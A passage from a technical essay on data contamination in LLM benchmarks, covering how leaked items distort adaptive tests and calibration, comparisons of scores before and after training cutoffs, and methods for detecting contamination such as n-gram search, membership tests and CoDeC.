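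Using a different model from the same company to mark the answers may not solve the problem. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families, though Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Organizers should use question writers and judges from several families, then recompute each model's score without the items that its own family wrote or marked. If the ranking changes, they should publish both rankings.

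## How old data contaminates a changing test

An adaptive test can't use a new question until its organizers have calibrated it on many existing models. They then keep it in the question bank for as long as it's useful. As the question ages, more models are exposed to it.

Consider an imaginary science test. In March its organizers write 1,000 questions based on that month's papers, and a language model generates another 1,000 from an old exam. In April they calibrate all 2,000 on 100 existing models. From May to December they test new models on about 40 questions each. Old data can affect the scores at every stage:

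| Stage | Stored data | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions from new papers | Older copies of the papers | A draft with the same results has been online since the autumn |
| Generating questions from the exam | Seed data | The model knows the original question or the fact behind it |
| Storing the questions | The item bank | Someone publishes the questions, and later models train on them |
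| Calibrating the questions | Answers from 100 older models | Some of these models had already seen some of the questions, so the difficulty values are wrong |
| Testing earlier models | Questions on developers' servers | A developer trains its next model on them |
| Testing a new model | Pages on the web | A model with web access finds an answer during the test |

### Leaks that survive rewriting

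Leaks from seed data are easy to overlook because the new questions look different from the old ones. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much of a leak's effect remains after such changes. Singh used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with one blank and four possible values for it. The right value depended on an arbitrary key that the task didn't explain, so a model could know it only from training. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, then compared their scores on every task. The table shows how many percentage points the training added.

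| Model and type of task | Original task | Reworded | Different database layout or programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Mistral 7B, database | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |

Rewording gave essentially no protection. The deeper change roughly halved the gain in one case and cut it by more than half in another, but made no real difference in the other two. The models had learned the link between key and answer, and all the new versions kept that link.

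### Fresh batches get old

A batch of test material stops changing once the organizers collect it, even though its source keeps producing more. The texts that Tan and colleagues collected in July 2026, like LiveCodeBench's last problems, become older relative to each new model.

Replacing questions regularly only partly solves this. Under LiveBench's plan to replace the oldest sixth of its questions every month, about a third of the test would be less than two months old after each update. A model whose training data ended two months earlier could have trained on the sources of the rest. The problem is worse for the imaginary science test because calibration takes time. Its March questions are two months old when the organizers first use them and nine months old by December.

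Organizers can make it harder for stored questions to reach training data. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes canary strings, unique markers that help developers find test files and remove them from their training data, but only if they look for the markers. Encryption stops web crawlers from reading the files, but the organizers normally have to decrypt a question before a model can answer it. Some systems use secure hardware or cryptography to keep both the test and the model private, but this requires extra computation. Organizers can also withhold the answers, though a developer with the questions may be able to work out many of the answers.

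Calibration can expose far more questions than the tests themselves. Giving 2,000 questions to 100 models means sending 200,000 questions, as many as in 5,000 adaptive tests of 40 questions each. Organizers can avoid this exposure by calibrating on open models run on their own machines, but those models may be too weak to calibrate the hardest questions.

### The same questions keep coming up

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, argue that adaptive testing avoids further contamination because each model answers a different subset of the items. An adaptive test sends each developer fewer questions than a full benchmark, but the subsets overlap a lot.

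If the program always chooses the most informative item, every model gets the same first question, because every model starts with the same ability estimate. The second question depends only on whether the first answer was right, so there are two possibilities. The first five questions can come from at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 items, however large the bank is. ATLAS always starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0, then chooses each later question at random from the five most informative items.

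Li and colleagues report that on HellaSwag, at ATLAS's strictest precision target, two models' tests shared 11% of their items on average. A static test has 100% overlap, but 41-item tests drawn uniformly at random from the bank of 5,600 would share only 0.7%. Overlap is higher when the bank is small. On college chemistry, which has a bank of 77 items, two tests shared 42% of their items even at the loosest target.

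Li and colleagues also report that average item exposure stayed below 12% on all five main benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the program avoided overusing items. Average exposure across a whole bank equals the test length divided by the number of items, whichever items the program picks. For HellaSwag that would be 0.7%, yet the reported figure is 3.9%. The most likely explanation is that the average leaves out items that no model received. If so, the program used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 items.

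A better measure is the exposure of the most-used item, both overall and among models of similar ability, as *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) recommends. An item might go to 5% of all models but 80% of the strongest ones. This matters for AI tests because a developer's next model is often close in ability to its last one. The new model is then most likely to get the same questions as the last one, and those are the questions most likely to be on the developer's servers.

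### Exposure limits and their cost

Human exams have the same problem, since people memorize questions and pass them on. In *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, Han (2018) compared several remedies in a simulation where 2,000 test-takers each answered 20 questions from a bank of 400. When the program always chose the most informative question, at least half of the bank went unused. Choosing at random from the few best questions, as ATLAS does, had little effect on precision but only slightly reduced how often the most-used questions appeared.

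The Sympson-Hetter method sets a firmer limit by sometimes skipping an item that the program has chosen. Suppose the program would choose an item for 80% of test-takers and the limit is 20%. It then gives the item about one in four of the times it chooses it, and otherwise moves on to the next-best item. The method is awkward for a dynamic benchmark because organizers find these probabilities by running simulations and have to recalculate them whenever any item in the bank changes.

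The fade-away method needs no advance simulations. It multiplies an item's information by C/U, where C is the usage limit and U is the number of times the item has appeared. If the limit is 100, an item with information of 0.56 counts as 2.24 after 25 uses and as 0.56 after 100. The method suits a changing item bank because it automatically favors new items. In Han's simulation, it greatly reduced the use of the most popular items, but rarely used ones didn't necessarily appear more often.

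Another method deals with the opening questions, where repetition is worst. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, on an international school test, describes a program that gives each unused item a weight of

w = (1 − s)R + sI

and chooses the item with the highest weight. Here s is the share of the test already completed, I is the item's information, and R is a random number between 0 and the highest information of any unused item. The first choice is completely random, and information counts for more as the test goes on. This costs relatively little precision, because the early ability estimates are too rough to identify the best item anyway. It does require a planned test length, so it doesn't fit a test that stops at a chosen level of precision without some adjustment.

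The harm done by any exposure limit depends on how good the substitute items are. In the earlier worked example, items a full unit too hard or too easy raised the number needed from 20 to 34, but items half a unit off would raise it only to 23. A large bank usually has close substitutes for items of middling difficulty but few for the easiest and hardest. When Han limited exposure separately within six ability groups, errors rose sharply for abilities below −1.5 and above 1.5. A strict limit could therefore do the most damage to comparisons between the best models. Writing more hard questions is a better solution, though it is more expensive.

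Organizers can also limit how often a developer takes the test. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (1993) notes that paper exams have long controlled the exposure of questions partly through rules on retakes. A similar rule for AI tests would have to cover all of a developer's models together, since a new version can benefit from questions given to an older one.

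### Contaminated calibration

Leaks can distort a test's difficulty values before a new model takes the test. If every calibration model has memorized an item, the damage is limited because organizers usually drop items that every model solves. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) mentions leakage as a possible cause of such items. A leak that reaches only some of the calibration models is more harmful because the item stays in the item bank with a distorted difficulty value.

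Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, and a random 30% of the calibration models have memorized it. A model that hasn't seen the item needs an ability of 1 to have an even chance of solving it. But across all the calibration models, the success rate reaches 50% at an ability of only 0.39. The two-parameter model will therefore underestimate the item's difficulty by roughly 0.6. If many items have this fault, a clean new model will look weaker than it is. Leaked anchors, as described earlier, can instead make a clean model look stronger.

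The three-parameter model handles this case better, because memorization by a random 30% of models looks the same as a guessing floor of 0.3. Zhuang and colleagues report that contaminated items had higher guessing values in controlled experiments on three benchmarks.

In practice, leaks are unlikely to be random, because newer models tend to be stronger and their training data is also more likely to include an old question. Without leaks, an item with a difficulty of 2 and the same discrimination of 1.5 is solved by 5% of models with an ability of 0 and 18% of models with an ability of 1. If 60% of the stronger group and none of the weaker group have memorized it, the stronger group's success rate rises to 67%. A two-parameter curve through the 5% and 67% success rates has a difficulty of 0.8 and a discrimination of 3.7.

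At its peak, the item now appears to give about six times as much information as it does, so the program tends to choose it for every model near that level. Adaptive selection usually avoids mislabeled items, but it can favor leaked ones. Leaks might explain some of the very sharp items in ATLAS's HellaSwag bank, though those could also be good questions.

Adding more calibration models won't necessarily reveal contamination. *RIDE* reports that the difficulty ranking of 2,000 items barely changed after adding up to five models to the original 35. This is good evidence that the estimates were stable, but the ranking would also have stayed the same if the new models had memorized the same items as the old ones.

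Organizers can calibrate a new question most cleanly soon after it is written, using models whose training ended before then. This conflicts somewhat with Hofmann and colleagues' advice to keep updating the calibration with newer models, which may have seen the old questions. Organizers should keep the original calibration and check for leaks before accepting that an old question has become easier.

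### How far leaked items can move a score

The following calculation is my own illustration and doesn't come from the studies above. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1.5, the bank has plenty of items at every difficulty, and the difficulty values are correct. Suppose also that the model has seen a share r of the items at every difficulty and always answers those correctly.

An adaptive test keeps choosing items whose difficulty matches its current estimate, so the estimate settles where the model gets half of its questions right. If θ is the model's true ability and θ* is the estimate, that happens when

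r + (1 − r) · logistic(a(θ − θ*)) = 0.5

Solving this gives an error of

θ* − θ = −ln(1 − 2r) / a

With r = 0.2, for example, the model gets 20 of every 100 questions right regardless of its ability, so it needs to solve only 30 of the other 80 to reach 50. It would solve 30 in 80 when the questions are 0.34 above its true ability, so the test overstates its ability by 0.34.

By comparison, on a fixed test whose questions all match the model's true ability, the model answers the 20 leaked questions correctly and solves half of the other 80, for a score of 60%. A model with an ability 0.27 higher would get the same score without any leaks.

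| Leaked share | Adaptive test: overstatement | Adaptive test: correct answers | Fixed test: overstatement | Fixed test: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 50% | 0.13 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.34 | 50% | 0.27 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.61 | 50% | 0.41 | 65% |
| 40% | 1.07 | 50% | 0.56 | 70% |
| 50% | Estimate climbs to the top of the bank | Over 50% until then | 0.73 | 75% |

The adaptive test does worse because correct answers to leaked items lead to harder questions. Without the leak, the model would have failed more of these, so each leaked item inflates the ability estimate more. Once half of the items have leaked, the model gets more than half of its questions right at any difficulty, and the estimate rises until the bank runs out of harder questions.

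The standard error can't be used to detect leaked items, because it depends on how well the items match the estimate, and they match it just as well as in a clean test. After 100 questions it is 0.13 with or without leaked items, but at r = 0.4 the real error is eight times as large. A longer test would reduce the standard error without reducing the real error. The percentage of correct answers doesn't reveal the leak either, since it is about 50% in both cases. Adding some deliberately mismatched questions would help. On items one unit above the estimate, a clean model should get about 18% right, while the contaminated model would get about 43%.

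The error doesn't depend on the model's true ability. If every model has seen the same share of the items, all their estimates rise by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the shares differ. For example, a model with a true ability of 0 that has seen 40% of the items would rank above a model with a true ability of 1 that has seen none.

This is a worst case because it assumes that models always answer leaked items correctly. In Singh's experiment, training on the answers corrected only about 4% to 14% of wrong answers. At that rate, a 40% leak would overstate ability by only 0.02 to 0.08. However, Singh scaled down the changes that training had made to the models, so the full effect could have been larger. Direct training on a test can come close to the worst case. In the *BeyondBench* experiment with MATH, it corrected about 95% of the model's wrong answers.

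The result also depends on which items leak. Suppose 40% of the items with difficulties below 0 have leaked and none of the harder ones have. A model with a true ability of 1 soon moves past the leaked items, and its estimate settles at the correct value. A model with a true ability of −0.5 gets an estimate of 0, where the leaked items end, so its error is 0.5 instead of 1.07.

If the leaks are mostly among old items, the overstatement depends on how often the program still chooses those items. Suppose 20% of the bank has leaked, but the leaked items are chosen so often that they make up 40% of the questions a model receives. The overstatement is then 1.07, not 0.34. If the newer items are also harder, a strong model may get few leaked items, and its score may be nearly correct. Organizers should therefore estimate the leaked share from the questions each model actually received, since the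 share for the whole bank can be too high or too low.

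## Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

Most developers keep their training data secret, so organizers usually can't look up which questions have leaked. If the questions have dates, organizers can check indirectly by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much worse on the later questions, a pattern called post-cutoff decay, some of the earlier ones may have leaked.

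The check has four steps:

1. Find the date when each question, or the material behind it, first became public.
2. Find the model's training cutoff.
3. Give the model questions from both sides of the cutoff, without web access.
4. Subtract the score on the older questions from the score on the newer ones.

Many researchers read a clear drop in scores after the cutoff as a sign of contamination. It can also mean that the cutoff date is wrong, that the newer questions are harder, or that they depend on facts more recent than the model's training data.

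### Early results from contest problems

Horace He reported in a social media post that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both with a training cutoff of September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before that date and 1,378 from after it. They also counted how often each problem's name appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how many copies of the problem a model could have seen.

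For the older problems, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that count was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program would pass a test, after allowing for the problem's difficulty. For the newer problems, the count made no difference. This is better evidence of contamination than a falling score, since harder problems would lower the score but wouldn't obviously remove the association between copies and success. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo was less clear, because the increase in odds was 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after, with overlapping margins of error.

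Roberts and colleagues also used Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. Neither model solved any of the 73 puzzles from after the cutoff. The researchers acknowledge that something else may have changed over time. In their data, for example, the typical input in the public Codeforces tests grew from 18 to 38 characters, and longer inputs may be harder to handle. GPT-4 had also trained on a small amount of material from after its official cutoff.

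*LiveCodeBench* found that DeepSeek's scores fell on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, GPT-4o's on those released after October 2023 and Codestral's on those released after January 2024. If the contests had simply become harder, all three models' scores should have fallen at about the same time. The DeepSeek date matched the model's release date, which LiveCodeBench uses as the cutoff when a developer hasn't published one.

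### Which cutoff?

A model can have more than one cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page, distinguishes between a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the model was trained on data up to July 2025. An auditor who used the February date would treat questions published in the next five months as clean, even though they may have been in the training data.

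*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measured training cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for sudden drops in their scores. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of a possible 2, dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its declared cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, as GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021.

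These measurements can miss material that was in a model's training data, because developers train some models to decline questions about recent events. The effective cutoff can also differ between sources. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source could end well before its reported cutoff, partly because new web crawls contain many old pages. An auditor who knows when a model's knowledge of news ends therefore can't tell exactly when its training data stopped including new contest problems.

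The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) should make training cutoff dates easier to find. Developers must give the month they last collected training data and say whether the model is still being trained on new data. The Commission began enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. The last collection date is the safest cutoff to use in an audit. It's also sensible to leave out questions from the months around the cutoff, since it's unclear which side they belong on.

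### Drops and missing drops

A model may do worse on new questions because the world has changed, even if it hasn't memorized any old ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tests models on recent medical cases, found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full dataset. It attributes the lower scores to both leaked cases and outdated medical knowledge.

A forecasting question is contaminated if the model already knows the outcome from its training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions whose outcomes were known before their cutoffs. Claude Opus ranked second on all 208 questions but ninth on the 94 uncontaminated ones. However, the samples are small. Qwen 2.5 7B got 55.6% of 27 older questions right and 39.8% of 181 newer ones, but the standard error of that gap is about ten points.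 With only 94 questions, closely matched models would also change rank even if nothing had leaked.

Steady scores after the training cutoff don't rule out contamination. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on recent exams and treats this as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the models' high scores. But new exams cover much the same medicine as old ones, so training on the old exams could raise scores on both.

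How researchers plot scores can also hide a drop. *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, plots the average score on all problems from a given year onward and looks for a "cliff". It found only gradual changes for six models. But suppose a model scores 60% on problems from each of the eight years before its cutoff and 40% on problems from each of the two years after. If every year has the same number of problems, this average starts at 56% and falls to 40% over eight years, never dropping by more than seven points in one step. Comparing the average score before the cutoff with the average after it would show the full 20-point drop.

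### *Test of Time*

In *Test of Time* (2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Zhang, Dev and colleagues asked whether decay depends on how the questions are written. They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the public archive arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions based on theorems in the papers, each with a single definite answer and requiring more than five steps of reasoning. After automatic filtering and a human check, 1,643 questions remained, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

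The researchers tested eight models, two each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with different training cutoffs. If the models had memorized useful parts of the older papers, they should have done worse on questions from the newer ones. In physics, all eight did slightly better on the newer questions. In mathematics, six did better, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.2 points and o3-mini lost 3.5. Across the 16 comparisons, scores rose by an average of 2.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78.

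That interval is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the 16 results were independent. All eight models answered the same questions, so an easier batch of newer questions would raise all their scores together. Most of the gain came from physics. The average change in mathematics was only 0.8 points, and the same calculation gives an interval of about −2.0 to 3.6. The results rule out a large, general drop on these questions, but not a small drop in mathematics.

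Individual results are even less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain, 5.9 points in physics, but its January 2025 cutoff left only five or six months of newer papers. With about 30 physics questions a month, the standard error of that gain is roughly four points.

The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five important terms from each paper's abstract. For example, one abstract described a framework for studying the stability of a certain kind of process, and the model had to supply the missing word. Three of the eight models answered these questions for 400 papers, and another copy of o4-mini judged their answers. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost after its cutoff.

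| Model | Written questions, physics | Written questions, mathematics | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |

With 2,000 blanks split about equally between older and newer papers, the standard error of each drop is at least two points, so none of these three drops is convincing alone. Blanks from an earlier collection of mathematics papers gave larger drops, 3.5 to 5.3 points, for GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two other ways of scoring the answers also showed drops, with one small exception. The pattern is fairly consistent, although the effect is small.

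Next, the researchers tried to remove a drop in scores after the training cutoff that others had already found. They had o4-mini rewrite the 400 problems in the first release of LiveCodeBench without changing the algorithm needed to solve them. For example, a problem about matching parentheses became one about matching square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on the newer original problems, but neither showed a clear drop on the rewritten ones. Two other models with a known drop were no longer available to test.

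The last comparison used multiple-choice questions about news events, taken from Wikipedia's archive of current events. Here o4-mini reworded the questions but kept the answer options.

| Change after cutoff (points) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | −7.59 | −1.04 | −2.65 |
| Reworded questions | −4.99 | +2.81 | −0.62 |

Rewording raised all three results, but GPT-4o mini still lost five points. Rewording a question about an election doesn't give a model the winner if the vote took place after its training cutoff. Any model should therefore score somewhat lower on news from after its cutoff, whether or not it had seen the test.

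### Has the leak stopped helping?

The missing drop has two possible explanations. Rewriting may prevent a model that has seen the paper from using what it remembers, which would make the rewritten benchmark's score fairer. Or the paper may still help the model, in which case the score is too high and the usual date comparison no longer reveals the leak.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers from that data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one written question from each. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 documents, including the 40 papers, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected the probability of a given answer.

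For the blanks, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the written questions, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and in the top three 25%. The 95% intervals for first place are about 62% to 88% for the blanks and 9% to 32% for the written questions, so forty papers are enough to show that the two kinds of question differ. But the experiment covers only one fairly small model and no contest problems.

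The result supports the idea that rewriting weakens memorization, but not that it eliminates it. Seven of the 40 written questions still led directly to their source, which would almost never happen by chance among 10,000 documents. The fill-in-the-blank questions repeat most of the abstract's wording, so it isn't surprising that their sources were easy to find. A source can also influence an answer's probability without helping the model answer correctly.

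Earlier experiments suggest the opposite. Singh found that rewording a leaked task left almost all of the benefit from training on its answer, and Sun and colleagues found that light rewording gave little protection. The changes to LiveCodeBench were also light. But if the leaks had still helped with the rewritten problems, the models should still have scored higher on the older ones than on the newer ones. The leaks could have helped without causing a drop only if something else cancelled or hid the difference.

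Leaked questions could raise a model's scores without causing a drop after the cutoff. The newer questions may be easier, and Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growing number of arXiv papers may include more trivial ones. If leaks added three points to the older scores and the newer questions were five points easier, scores would rise by two points after the cutoff, which is about the rise observed. Training on old questions may also help with new ones of the same type, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with semantic duplicates. That would raise scores on both sides of the cutoff.

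Wrong cutoffs could hide part of a drop. Pęzik and colleagues measured where news knowledge ended for five of the eight models. DeepSeek-R1-0528's ended in July 2024, the cutoff that *Test of Time* used, but the other four models' knowledge fell off two to seven months before the dates used. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap is seven months, which covers about a third of the questions counted as older. If the model had seen none of the papers from those months, a real drop of six points would look like four. Wrong cutoffs can't be the whole explanation, though, because the blanks showed a drop with the same cutoffs.

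The effect of a leak can also fade during training and return later. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a small Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems jumped when the model trained on the test, then fell back to the level of a clean model as training continued. But after post-training, which prepares a model for users, nearly all the contaminated models tested scored more than two points higher than clean ones. A date comparison on a model that hasn't finished training could therefore miss a leak that affects the released version's scores.

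*Test of Time* can't determine which explanation is right because it has no copies of the models trained without the source papers. A decisive experiment would train two copies of a model, only one of them on the papers, and give both the same written questions. If the copy trained on the papers scored no better, rewriting would have prevented memorization from raising its score. The study does show that the same papers can produce a drop in scores after the cutoff or no drop, depending on the form of the question.

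Zhang, Dev and colleagues say they don't take a lack of decay to mean a lack of contamination, and they recommend checking the result against other methods. They cite the 40 papers as a case of contamination without decay, but this overstates the evidence. All 40 papers were in the training data, so that experiment had no newer papers on which scores could drop.

### A better comparison

An evaluator can get more from the same dated questions by keeping two versions of each and testing models with different cutoffs:

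1. Collect questions whose answers don't depend on recent events, from a period that extends well beyond both cutoffs.
2. Keep the original wording and write a new version of each question, using the same method for old and new questions. Check that the answers are still correct.
3. Choose an older and a newer model with cutoffs at least several months apart.
4. Give both models both versions, with the same settings and no web access.
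5. Compare how much each model's score changes between questions from the period between the two cutoffs and questions from after both.

The new versions should be private and recent, because training data can contain rewritten questions too. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the models' developers searched their post-training data for copies, paraphrases and translations of test questions, and removed 20,671 samples that matched 1,808 benchmark questions.

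Suppose the older model's training data ends in December 2023 and the newer model's in December 2024. The newer model may have seen the 2024 questions, but neither has seen the 2025 ones. The scores might look like this:

| Version | Model | 2024 questions | 2025 questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Older | 50% | 46% | −4 |
| Original | Newer | 68% | 56% | −12 |
| Rewritten | Older | 48% | 44% | −4 |
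| Rewritten | Newer | 58% | 54% | −4 |

The older model hasn't seen any of these questions, so its four-point drop suggests that the 2025 questions are harder. The newer model drops by 12 points on the originals, and a leak could explain the extra eight points. On the rewritten questions it drops by only four, the same as the older model, so the benefit seems to depend on the original wording. If it had scored 65% on the rewritten 2024 questions instead of 58%, its drop would have been 11 points, and the leak would seem to help even after rewriting. If neither version had shown an extra drop, the model could still have been contaminated, for example if training on the old questions had also helped it answer the new ones.

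The method assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by about the same amount. That may not hold if one model is much stronger, so it's better to use several models on each side. *ConStat* (2024), a statistical test for contamination, also uses a set of reference models to allow for differences in difficulty.

This comparison also takes a lot of questions. With 500 from each year, the standard error of the eight-point difference is about 4.5 points if the four scores are independent, so the difference could still be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to two points would take about 2,500 questions from each year. The actual error may be somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions. Even so, an audit with a hundred or so questions on each side can detect only very large leaks.

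## Other tests for contamination

A date comparison can miss leaks that raise scores on both sides of the cutoff, and it can't identify which questions leaked. Other tests check for traces of the questions themselves. The choice among them depends mostly on whether an auditor has access to the training data, the model's token probabilities, or only its answers.

### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for test items, and outsiders can do the same for models with public training data, such as OLMo 2. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OLMo-Detect* to find texts that OLMo 2 hadn't been trained on. They used the same kind of overlap search that had found MMLU items in web crawls, but with strings of 13 words or word pieces. They counted a text as unseen if fewer than 20% of its strings appeared in the training data. An earlier collection, MIMIR,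 set the limit at 80%, which lets through texts that mostly overlap with the training data.

A match shows that the wording is in the training data, but not that the answer is there too or that the overlap raised the model's score.

Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the search covers only one wording. A search for matching runs of 13 words would miss a copied 30-word question if its tenth and twentieth words had been changed, because the longest unchanged run would be 10 words. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for copied passages of at least 40 words and acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased copies may remain. This kind of search also misses translations. Searching for shorter runs would catch more altered copies but would also match more ordinary phrases.

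### Membership tests

An auditor without the training data may still be able to see the probability that the model gives each token of a text. Membership tests use these probabilities to estimate whether the model trained on the text. The simplest test averages the logarithms of the probabilities, on the theory that a model gives higher probabilities to text it trained on.

Easy text is also predictable, whether or not the model has seen it. Several tests try to correct for this. The zlib test divides the score by the text's compressed size, so that repetition alone doesn't make text look familiar. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20%. A reference test subtracts the score that a similar model gives the same text, which works best if that model hasn't seen the text.

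Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Some early results were misleadingly good because the seen texts were Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the unseen ones were from after 2023. A program could tell many of them apart by their words, without using the model.

Shi and colleagues matched their seen and unseen texts on length and vocabulary, and on quality and date where they could. A program that looked only at the words then did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The best of 18 membership tests on four sizes of OLMo 2 had an average AUC of just 0.68. Two tests reached that score, including Zlib, one of the simplest. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. A high or low score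 can therefore reflect the comparison texts more than the training data.

Banaei and colleagues measured how much trace a single exposure to a document leaves in a model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They then repeated a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training on this data. As a reference, they used the official model, which had trained on the same data without the added documents.

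For documents that were new to the model and were inserted once, the effect was clear on average, with the inserted document becoming more predictable than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the reference test had an AUC of only 0.767, even with a reference that no real auditor would have. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it flagged 3.8% of seen ones. Without a reference, the best test had an AUC of 0.566.

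With those error rates, most of the items the test flags would be clean. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 items in a bank have leaked. The test flags 19 of the leaked items (3.8% of 500) and 95 clean ones (1% of 9,500), so only 17% of the flagged items have leaked. It misses the other 481 leaked items. If only 20 items had leaked, the test would flag about one of them along with 100 clean ones. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common leaks are, as well as on the test's error rates.

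Repetition makes detection easier. For scientific papers, the share detected at the same threshold rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough, since there were only about 100 pairs at each number of exposures. A benchmark question that many websites have copied should be easier to detect than one that appeared once.

### Testing a whole set of questions

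Weak evidence about single texts can add up. In the same experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted group. Using an earlier public version of the model as the reference raised the number of pairs needed to 87.

Adding more texts doesn't fix a poor match, however, and only makes a wrong result look more certain. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data also became more predictable, by 0.042 on the log-probability scale, because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 more. An auditor who compared the papers with unrelated text would mistake the model's familiarity with the subject for exposure to those papers.

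Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, retested three methods that check whole datasets for contamination. Across 25 models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). One of them, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several membership scores and compares the suspect questions with questions the model hasn't seen. It correctly detected that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. It also flagged the training questions of MMLU and the reading benchmark DROP at all three model sizes, although OLMo 2 hadn't trained on either.

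Those false alarms probably occurred because a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style. Dataset Inference was right in 12 of the 18 OLMo 2 cases. Answering "not trained on" every time would have been right in 15, but it would have missed the GSM8K exposure.

A simpler test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. An auditor could shuffle the file 99 times and measure the probability of all 100 versions, including the original. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that hasn't seen the file is equally likely to assign the highest probability to any version, so the published order has only a 1% chance of ranking highest.

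A positive result is good evidence that the model trained on the file, as long as the questions are in an arbitrary order and not sorted by topic or difficulty. A negative result means little if the developer shuffled the questions, or if the questions entered the training data separately from different websites.

### CoDeC

Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, avoids the need for a separate unseen set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It has four steps:

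1. Measure the average log-probability that the model gives the tokens of one item.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure the first item's log-probability again.
3. Subtract the first result from the second.
4. Repeat for every item. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that became less predictable.

If the model hasn't seen the dataset, the extra item usually makes the tested item easier to predict because it shows the model the dataset's format, vocabulary and style. For example, the tested item's average log-probability might rise from −2.0 to −1.7, which raises the typical probability of a token from about 14% to 18%. The tested item then doesn't count toward the score. If the model has learned the dataset, the extra item adds little new information and may disrupt what the model has memorized. The average might then fall from −0.6 to −0.9, or from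 about 55% to 41% per token, and the tested item counts. The score is the percentage of tested items that become less predictable, so 870 out of 1,000 gives a score of 87%.

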